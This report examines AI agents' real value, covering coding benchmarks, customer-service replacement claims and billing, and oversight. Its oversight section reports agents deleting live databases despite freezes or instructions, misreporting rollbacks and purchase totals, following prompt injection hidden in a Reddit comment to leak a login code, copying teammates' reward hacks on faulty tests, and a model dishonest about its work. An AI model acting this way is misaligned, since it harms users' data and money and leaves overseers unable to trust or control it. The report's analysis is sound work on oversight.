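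In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines separately. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainers classed this as a blocker.

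Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 67% more files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50% to 23.9%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

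The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Since blocked changes score zero and no change can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of the changes must have had no blockers. If those changes scored 85% on average, they would make up about 58% of the total, well above the break-even rate for the library upgrade but below the 67% needed for the refund rules.

The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent might fix the reported bug but leave the same bug in neighbouring code. A reviewer can find this mistake only by reading code the agent did not change, so checking the work can take nearly as much effort as doing it.

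Cognition has a commercial interest in a benchmark for coding agents, and it kept the first version's tasks private to stop models from training on them. However, it published a poor result for its own model, and Artificial Analysis runs its own 132-task implementation of the benchmark for *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. A fair reading should also consider that maintainers often send back human contributors' first attempts.

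Devin's home page describes an agent that won't stop until its work is ready to merge. Cognition's announcement of FrontierCode 2.0 is much more cautious and hard to reconcile with that description. Drawing on its experience with Devin, the company writes that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved", because models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated limits, so people have to intervene.

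### How far expertise matters

Someone who knows the subject can give better instructions and spot mistakes sooner, which should raise p and lower C. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 supports this. People usually did the planning and left the execution to Claude. When they also kept control of the execution, Claude took about eight actions per request, compared with about 16 when Claude did most of the planning.

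Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand rather than their programming skill. An accountant who has never programmed in Python, but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month, counts as an expert. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model judged that the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests.

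| | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate knowledge of the subject. A programming background mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

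The verified rates can't be used as estimates of p, because they are low partly due to successful work that leaves no firm evidence in a transcript. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but the expertise ratings may still be somewhat circular. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

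The same study suggests that users spent less of their effort on repairs as models improved. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October to 19% in April. Some of that fall may reflect people using Claude Code for other things, since writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%.

### Why programming comes closest

Sellers' claims have come closest to the truth in programming, and the break-even formula may help explain why. Tests keep C low because a computer can run thousands of them in minutes. Version control keeps R low because it stores every earlier state of a program, so a programmer can undo a bad change. It doesn't protect a company's live data, however, and agents have deleted databases. The users are also often experts who would notice the same mistakes in their own work.

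An agent that emails customers or issues refunds has few of these advantages. Someone who hires an agent because they lack a skill, such as a shopkeeper who needs a contract, will also have trouble checking the result.

However, the gain is limited because coding is only part of a programmer's job. Cognition says coding takes only 20% of engineering time, and the rest goes to planning, reviewing and other work. If so, an agent that did all the coding perfectly, without instructions or checks, would save at most a fifth of an engineer's time unless it also helped with other tasks. In *Cognition*, a profile of the company for the investment firm Contrary, Yuan and Chen list getting changes through review among the things that hold software teams back. An agent that produces more changes adds to the work waiting for review.

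The person who saves time may also not be the one who checks the work. A contributor who sends an open-source project an unchecked, agent-written change saves time, but the volunteer who maintains the project might lose an hour finding out that the change doesn't work.

### What adoption can show

People still use coding agents. According to METR, Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by February 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

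So many people probably wouldn't keep using coding agents if they got nothing from them, and professional programmers are better placed than most customers to notice a useless tool. Some developers turned down $50 an hour from METR to avoid working without AI. Liquid AI renewed its Devin subscription after a dismal first test.

But neither usage nor revenue measures net benefit. Someone who uses an agent for 20 hours a week could be spending all of that time instructing it and checking its work, which the formula subtracts from the benefit. A count of commits includes code that someone later had to repair. Subscriptions show that buyers believe an agent is worth its price, but the developers in METR's first trial also believed their AI tools helped, and they worked 19% slower with them.

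## Replacement: agents sold as customer service and sales staff

An agent replaces a worker when a company can get the job done without that person. This is harder than saving time. If a coding agent saves a programmer two hours a day, the company still employs the programmer, who can use that time for other work.

Sellers of "AI employees" rely on a short argument:

1. The agent does the worker's tasks.
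2. It costs less than the worker's salary.
3. So a company can replace the worker with the agent.

Customer service is the best place to test the claim that agents can replace staff. Agents have handled millions of real customer enquiries since 2024, some large companies have cut staff as a result, and several sellers charge only for the enquiries they count as settled.

### Why 60% of the enquiries isn't 60% of the job

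The evidence for the first premise is usually the share of enquiries that agents handle, and agents tend to get the easy ones. Suppose a team of ten answers 1,000 enquiries, of which 600 are simple questions that take five minutes each and 400 are disputes that take 20. An agent that takes over all the simple questions handles 60% of the enquiries but saves only 3,000 of the team's 11,000 working minutes, or 27%. The company could then manage with seven or eight people, rather than the four that a 60% cut would leave. A shop with one service worker would save 27% of that person's time but couldn't cut the job.

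Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that simple enquiries will become fully automated and people will handle the more nuanced ones. Staff also do useful work that counts of enquiries leave out, such as noticing that forty customers have complained about the same faulty kettle.

The second premise is sounder. At $2 each, 1,000 settled enquiries cost $2,000, less than a month's pay for one full-time worker in most rich countries. But the company still has to pay staff to handle the enquiries the agent doesn't settle, and somebody has to keep the agent's information up to date.

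Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the agent's tasks made up a whole job, or enough of several people's jobs that a company could combine the remaining work into fewer jobs.

### Deflection, containment and resolution

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent about a refund, gets a wrong answer, closes the chat and phones the airline the next day. Companies commonly count such conversations in three ways.

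- Deflection is the share of enquiries kept from a human.
- Containment is the share of conversations that end without a human joining.
- Resolution is the share of enquiries that the seller counts as settled by the agent without a human.

The traveller's chat was contained. An airline that looked only at its chat system would also count it as deflected, although a member of staff had to deal with the problem by phone. Some sellers' definitions would also count it as resolved.

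A company can therefore have a high deflection rate and still provide poor service. In *Smarsh Scales Salesforce's Agentforce After Delivering Strong Customer Support Results* (2026), a September press release, the software company Smarsh reported a deflection rate of 72% for its agent, Archie. This suggests that Archie spares Smarsh's staff a lot of work, but some of the customers who didn't reach staff may have given up.

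### What triggers a charge

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, sells a customer service agent of the same name. Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), and began selling its own Agentforce Help Agent in July. The terms in the table come from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* and from *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* by Martin, who questioned a Salesforce executive about the details.

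| What the customer does | Fin | Agentforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 | $2 |
| Leaves without a word after an answer | $0.99 | $2, if there were at least two turns of messages |
| Says that the answer didn't help | No charge | No charge |
| Asks for a person | Usually no charge | No charge, unless the final feedback is positive |

Both sellers charge for conversations in which the customer stops replying. Fin, when it runs on other companies' help desk software, treats an enquiry as resolved if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of its last answer. Salesforce waits two hours in a text chat and ten minutes on a voice call. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive, Prasad Raje, replied that Salesforce can't see why people leave.

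Some marketing describes billing terms that are more generous than the actual ones. Salesforce promised at the launch that there would be no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but this is true only if the customer says so or asks for a person before leaving. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. According to Sher, Fin also charges for customers who leave frustrated, unless the agent detects this and passes them to a person.

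Fin can charge for enquiries that people finish. If a buyer sets up a procedure that ends with a handover to staff, such as collecting the details of a damaged parcel, Fin charges $0.99 for completing the procedure. That may be worth the money, but staff still have to settle the enquiry.

### A bill for 1,000 enquiries

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, apart from the two sellers' prices. A company receives 1,000 enquiries. Its agent passes 400 to staff, and the seller bills the other 600 as resolved. Of those 600 customers, 150 then phone about the same problem. Each enquiry that reaches staff costs the company $5.

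| | According to the bill | After the phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by the agent | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |
| Handled by staff | 400 | 550 |
| Fin's charge per settled problem | $0.99 | $1.32 |
| Salesforce's charge per settled problem | $2.00 | $2.67 |
| Total cost with Fin | $2,594 | $3,344 |
| Saving compared with staff alone ($5,000) | $2,406 | $1,656 |

The agent still saves money, but nearly a third less than you would calculate from the bill. A manager who cut the service team by 60% would be short-staffed from the first week. The agent settled 450 at most, because some customers who never called back may have given up.

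Fin gives some protection against this by deducting the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Its terms don't offer a deduction if the customer phones or opens a new chat instead. If the agent gave another unhelpful answer in the new chat and the customer left again, the company would pay twice for one unsolved problem.

### Whether payment by result makes the claim credible

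Payment by result gives a seller a reason to reduce failures that lose it revenue. The seller would earn nothing from an agent that sent every customer to a human, so it must at least believe that many conversations will end without a human. It has much less reason to worry about customers who leave quietly with a wrong answer, because it earns the same from them as from satisfied customers.

Salesforce also sells the same kind of work by the action. Its *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of a customer asking where an order is, which takes two actions and costs $0.20. A thousand such enquiries would cost $200 by the action, whether or not the agent resolved them, and $1,200 at $2 per resolution with a 60% resolution rate. Salesforce would earn more from charging by result as long as it could count more than one enquiry in ten as resolved, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that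 the agent resolves most of them. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the price per resolution covers data charges and the price per action does not. The two prices would be the same for a conversation that takes 20 actions.

Paying by result is a kind of insurance against the agent failing, and it may be worth having for a company that can't estimate how well an agent will do. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution* reports that 18.7% of 830 software decision makers surveyed in the first half of 2026 used outcome-based pricing. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts that this kind of pricing will lead to "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math".

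Both sellers let buyers check the count by looking up the conversations behind the bill. A transcript shows whether the seller followed its own rule, but often not whether the customer's problem was solved. To check that, a company could count a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't get in touch about it again, through any channel, within about two weeks. It could also send a random tenth of enquiries straight to staff and compare how many customers from each group come back. Simulated customer service tests use a stricter standard for results than either seller's bill, because they check whether the right booking or refund ends up in the database.

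### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim of replacement. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant built on OpenAI's models, it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The announcement, reproduced by OpenAI and based on Klarna's own figures, also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries and predicted that the assistant would add $40 million to that year's profit.

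The figure of 700 is an estimate of how many people would be needed to do the assistant's work, not a count of people who left. It implies about 3,300 conversations a month per person. OODA Loop reported that in 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, formerly the work of about 800 people, or about 1,600 errands each. Unless an errand involves about twice as much work as a conversation, Klarna's estimate of what one person can do had halved.

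Most of these people probably weren't Klarna employees. HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished* quotes the company as saying that four or five large outside firms supported its customer service. Klarna could therefore use fewer of those firms' staff without laying off any of its own.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers would always be able to reach a human. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that the new hiring scheme had two freelance agents at that point, and that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left other jobs. Many people nevertheless took Siemiatkowski's statement as the end of the experiment. Futurism described Klarna as scrambling to hire back the workers it had cut, and cited a Business Insider report that it had moved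 engineers and marketers into customer support.

Klarna kept the assistant too. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up 19% from $42 million a year earlier. Active users rose by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. In the second quarter of 2026, spending in the same category was $58 million, up from $51 million (Klarna, 2026). These figures cover more than the assistant's work, so they can't prove or disprove the $60 million in savings. They are much more consistent with the assistant slowing the growth in costs than with it making a department unnecessary.

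Klarna also reports that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with its human agents. But if the assistant gets the easier questions, its customers should be easier to please, so an equal score would be less impressive. Leggett told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off people who knew the business well.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

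In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" on its enquiries line. It reversed the decision in August. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the jobs had not been redundant, and that it had apologised to the employees.

The bank had expected the bot to cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025), and told the union that it was already reducing the load on staff. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the union disputed this after talking to its members. The union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

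The expected reduction of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs, even if the bot had achieved it. Forty-five full-time employees work about 1,700 hours a week in total, so each avoided call would have had to save about 50 minutes of work to make all their jobs unnecessary. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people.

The case involved a small share of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre staff, but it is unusually good evidence because the employer admitted the mistake. It doesn't show that the technology was useless, and the bank went on using agents. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank was extending an agent that connects customers to the right kind of support, which is a more modest task than replacing the staff who provide it.

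### Salesforce's own support staff

The strongest case for replacement comes from Salesforce, which sells an AI agent product called Agentforce and put it on its own help site in early 2025. That year its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut about 4,000 of its roughly 9,000 customer support jobs, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. He said AI agents now handled half of the conversations and people handled the rest.

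Salesforce gave a milder account in its official statement, quoted in VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). It said that the number of support cases had fallen, that it no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and similar work. Those transfers explain only part of the fall of 4,000 in support staff. The rest presumably came from layoffs and from people who left and were not replaced.

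This deployment lasted and grew. A few months after the launch, Salesforce reported 2.6 million conversations and a resolution rate of 63%. By summer 2026, it reported 4.3 million conversations and a rate of 70%. If both are running totals and the definition of a resolution stayed the same, the agent resolved about 80% of the 1.7 million conversations in between, up from 63% in the earlier period.

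Salesforce has an incentive to make its product look good, and it decides what counts as resolved. The questions on its help site may also be easy for an agent, since they concern software that the company has documented in detail. But unlike Klarna's 700, the 4,000 were jobs that Salesforce stopped paying for. If Benioff's figure is right, the agents probably replaced a good deal of human work, by taking over enough of the support staff's enquiries for the company to run a smaller team.

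### Automated sales representatives

A sales development representative finds potential customers, writes to them and books meetings for more senior salespeople. The start-ups 11x and Artisan sell agents for this job. Artisan advertised its agent on billboards with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans" but continued to hire people.

The best-known account of customers abandoning an AI sales agent concerns 11x. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that the company had displayed the logos of businesses that were not its customers. One of them, the data company ZoomInfo, had tried the agent briefly and found that it did significantly worse than its own sales staff. TechCrunch's sources also described a period in which 11x lost 70 to 80% of the customers it signed. That estimate came from insiders rather than published accounts, and today's models are much better than those of early 2025. It is still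 relevant to the claim that agents can replace staff, because these buyers had been willing to pay for an artificial salesperson and chose not to continue after trying one.

Sales work may be harder to hand over to an AI agent than support. A support agent can look up the right answer in a help article, and the customer wants a reply. Most strangers who receive a sales email don't want it, and if every company can send thousands of tailored emails at almost no cost, each one is probably worth less. The agent's vendor can easily count emails and meetings, but the buyer may wait months to find out whether any led to a sale.

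Newer products handle a narrower part of the job, answering people who have already shown interest. Fin charges $9.99 for each prospect that its agent qualifies under the client's criteria and passes on, and $0.99 for each one it rejects. An agent that qualified 100 prospects and rejected 400 would cost $1,395. In Salesforce's example, an agent explains the difference between two products and books a meeting, which costs $2 if billed by the conversation and $0.30 to $0.60 if billed by the action. Neither company's price depends on making a sale, which is ultimately what employers hire sales staff to do.

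### Returns and cancellations across companies

Examples from single companies are easy to cherry-pick, so evidence from many companies would be better, but there is little of it and most comes from firms that sell AI or advice about it. IBM, which sells both, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in early 2025. Ivanova reports that only one in four AI projects in that survey had delivered the promised return and that 16% had spread across the whole company. The survey is now old and covered all kinds of AI projects, not just agents. Its most useful finding may be that 64% of the executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefit. A long list of corporate customers is therefore poor evidence that an agent pays for itself.

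Gartner forecasts that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. Even then, it may be hard to tell what the cancellations mean. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank both reversed staffing decisions but kept using AI agents, so neither would count as a cancellation.

In July 2026, Gartner's *The AI Agent Reality Check* advised companies to use agents where the work is "dynamic" but mistakes do little harm to the business. Much of customer service fits this description, since a customer who gets the wrong opening hours can ask again. But a customer who gets the wrong advice about a mortgage may lose a house. Gartner's advice implies that the remaining staff will spend their time on enquiries where mistakes do more harm, so a company that lets its most experienced staff go first would be making a serious error.

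### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, which is small compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The layoffs would still matter a great deal in a field such as customer support if they were concentrated there.

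A company's statement that it cut jobs because of AI doesn't show that an agent now does the work. The company might have cut staff because sales were falling or because it had hired too many people, and investors would probably rather hear about AI. Leggett wondered whether Klarna's claims were related to its preparations to go public. The Australian union accused the Commonwealth Bank of using AI as cover for cutting costs.

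Offshoring makes the reasons for layoffs harder to separate. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced a parliamentary inquiry in November 2026 into thousands of job cuts linked to both AI and offshore hiring. If a bank introduces an agent, closes a call centre in Brisbane and opens one in Manila, it can truthfully mention AI when it announces the layoffs, even though people still answer the phones. Information Age reported in 2025 that the Commonwealth Bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, months after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia.

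A company may also cut jobs because it expects an agent to do the work later. The Commonwealth Bank announced its cuts because it expected fewer calls. If the union had not objected, those 45 jobs would have been counted in the statistics as lost to AI, even though team leaders were answering the phones.

Goldman's layoff total can also understate replacement, because an agent could take over all of a person's work without causing a layoff. Salesforce lays nobody off when it leaves a support job vacant, and when Klarna needs fewer people from an outside call centre, that firm may move them to another client.

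## Oversight: what goes wrong unattended and what supervision costs

A company that replaces a worker with an agent also loses someone who might have noticed the agent's mistakes. Whoever oversees the agent has to see what it is about to do, understand what that will affect, and be able to stop it before the damage is done.

A person can click "approve" without overseeing what an agent does. Suppose an agent changing a flight asks the traveller for permission to "submit form 3 of 4", and form 3 also cancels the return flight. If she clicks yes, she is a human in the loop, because the agent needed her consent to continue, but nobody has overseen the cancellation. She could have oversight without approving anything if the airline emailed her about every change and let her reverse it within a day.

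### Why agents do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions by cause. An agent may misjudge what an action affects, understand the goal but go further than the user authorised, or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in something it reads (prompt injection). The fourth cause is a model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it wasn't seeing in practice.

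On 24 April 2026, a coding agent misjudged what its action would affect and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of the software when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds, and it also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

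When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading much into this "confession", since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. But Railway, the hosting company, gives a similar account. In its article *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something else. So the agent was overeager as well as mistaken, and many real incidents probably have more than one cause.

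Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and had recovered the data by Monday.

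In early 2025, OpenAI's Operator exceeded its authority in a simpler way, by buying something it had only been asked to find. A Washington Post columnist, whose account the NZ Herald reprinted, asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged in to grocery services so that it could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. The columnist was away from his computer when he got a phone notification that he had just bought something. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, which came to $31.43 with the tip and fees, but it reported the total as $19.68.

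Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that it had fallen short of its own safeguards and promised stricter ones. The basic weakness was that the agent itself had to identify when to ask. If the shop or the card company had required the confirmation, the purchase would have been blocked even if Operator failed to ask.

### How prompt injection works

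Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives everything as text. When an agent searches an inbox, the scaffold gives the model the emails along with the user's request. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and treat the rest as information, but models sometimes follow instructions in the emails too. A stranger can therefore send the traveller an email instructing any agent that reads it to forward her latest booking confirmation to another address. The agent might do so while looking for her flight, and she might never see the stranger's email.

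In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment and had Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the user's inbox, and posted both on Reddit, where an attacker could have used them to take over the account. Because the researchers staged the attack, it is evidence that a product on sale was vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

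An agent's past record is a poor guide to its risk from malicious instructions in messages. One that has handled 10,000 ordinary emails without trouble may never have received a hostile one, and attackers can keep rewriting their instructions until something works. The damage depends on the agent's access. An agent that reads strangers' messages but can't see private files or send anything has little private information to expose and no means of sending it out. But a personal assistant needs most of that access to be useful.

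### When the instruction was to do nothing

In two other well-known incidents, the user had explicitly told the agent to wait.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. He had frozen the project to prevent any changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work.

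Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have abandoned data he could easily have restored. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollbacks, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

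The second user, Summer Yue, is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real one it started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

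Yue said the real inbox was too big. When the text in front of a model reaches the maximum length, the scaffold condenses the earlier parts so that the agent can continue, which is called context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this happened during the task, and Yue said it caused the agent to lose her instruction. Her weeks of testing hadn't covered this, presumably because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

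Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says it deleted the entire inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent only "attempted" to delete emails. It is unclear whether Yue recovered any emails.

Both the freeze and the order to wait relied on the agent to comply. Crane's project at PocketOS also had written rules against destructive commands, and he concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". A limit on access is much more dependable. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, it couldn't have deleted any messages even after losing all her instructions. It also couldn't have tidied the inbox, but she had asked only for suggestions.

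### What supervision costs

Goldman's article contrasts Yue's experience with that of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote about waking up to find that his agent had done eight hours of work. Most of the people Goldman interviewed gave accounts closer to Yue's. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, said most agents in big companies "absolutely require a babysitter". Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant, said people tend either to trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or to check everything and wonder why AI makes more work for them. One investor described a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents.

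Approving each action is the most obvious form of supervision, but people soon stop paying attention. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. The company reported earlier in 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a careful user would accept 93% of them too. To tell whether users were careful, you would need to know how many of the dangerous requests they accepted. Still, habit likely explains much of the high rate. The same users reject whole plans far more often, so they do say no when a request is worth thinking about.

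Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a week and a person has to approve each one. That makes hundreds of requests a day, and nobody reads that many. Sixteen of the week's actions would be irreversible, going by the 0.8% share in Anthropic's February data.

| What the person reviews | Requests | Time for each | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, carefully | 2,000 | 15 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
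| Every action, by habit | 2,000 | 2 seconds | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Irreversible actions only, carefully | 16 | 1 minute | 16 minutes |

Careful review of every action takes a full working day. Approving actions by habit still takes over an hour and catches very little. Reviewing only the irreversible actions is by far the best use of time, but something has to identify them correctly. The agent can't be relied on for this, since the one at PocketOS apparently mistook a live database for a test copy. A human reviewer might have made the same mistake, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. But Railway could tell that its customer was about to delete a volume and could have asked for confirmation.

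Sellers now let a second model do some of the approving, and it misses some dangerous actions.

Making actions reversible can take less work than either kind of approval. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the direct connection the agent used had no such delay, and Railway has since added one. Nobody at PocketOS could have reacted within nine seconds, but two days would have been enough. An undo period works for deleted files and databases but not for a leaked password, and a payment may be hard to get back.

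### Cheating that spreads between agents

Supervision gets harder when agents work in teams, because they can copy one another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

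When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Companies that run teams of agents should therefore probably delete rejected work from shared files as well as mark it.

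Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early enough. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. The number was 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

Models differed greatly in how often they cheated. With one accepted cheat in the record, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models or settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

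The experiments don't show how common such outbreaks are in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The cheating also didn't always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

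### How buyers and sellers have responded

Buyers may be growing more cautious. VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change live systems based on automated checks, without human review. Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share that already did so or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

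The August survey had 140 respondents. The 56% excludes the 16% whose organisations don't use autonomous agents, so it represents about 66 of 118 people. Sampling error alone would give it a margin of about nine percentage points either way. The two surveys also questioned different self-selected groups, which may not have been alike. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools supposedly rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and companies rarely adopt software that fast. Trust also fell among respondents with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so the overall drop wasn't simply due to August's sample having more of them. But one month's change in a small survey is weak evidence of a trend.

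In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that, at least once in the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. For a large company, that could mean one failure in millions of uses.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also had a problem that OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pushed ahead without asking permission and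 sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without human help, but it was less safe to leave unsupervised. A buyer who looked only at its ability to work alone would have thought it an improvement. Its dishonesty added to the risk, because a user who returns after an hour often has little to go on except the agent's own report.

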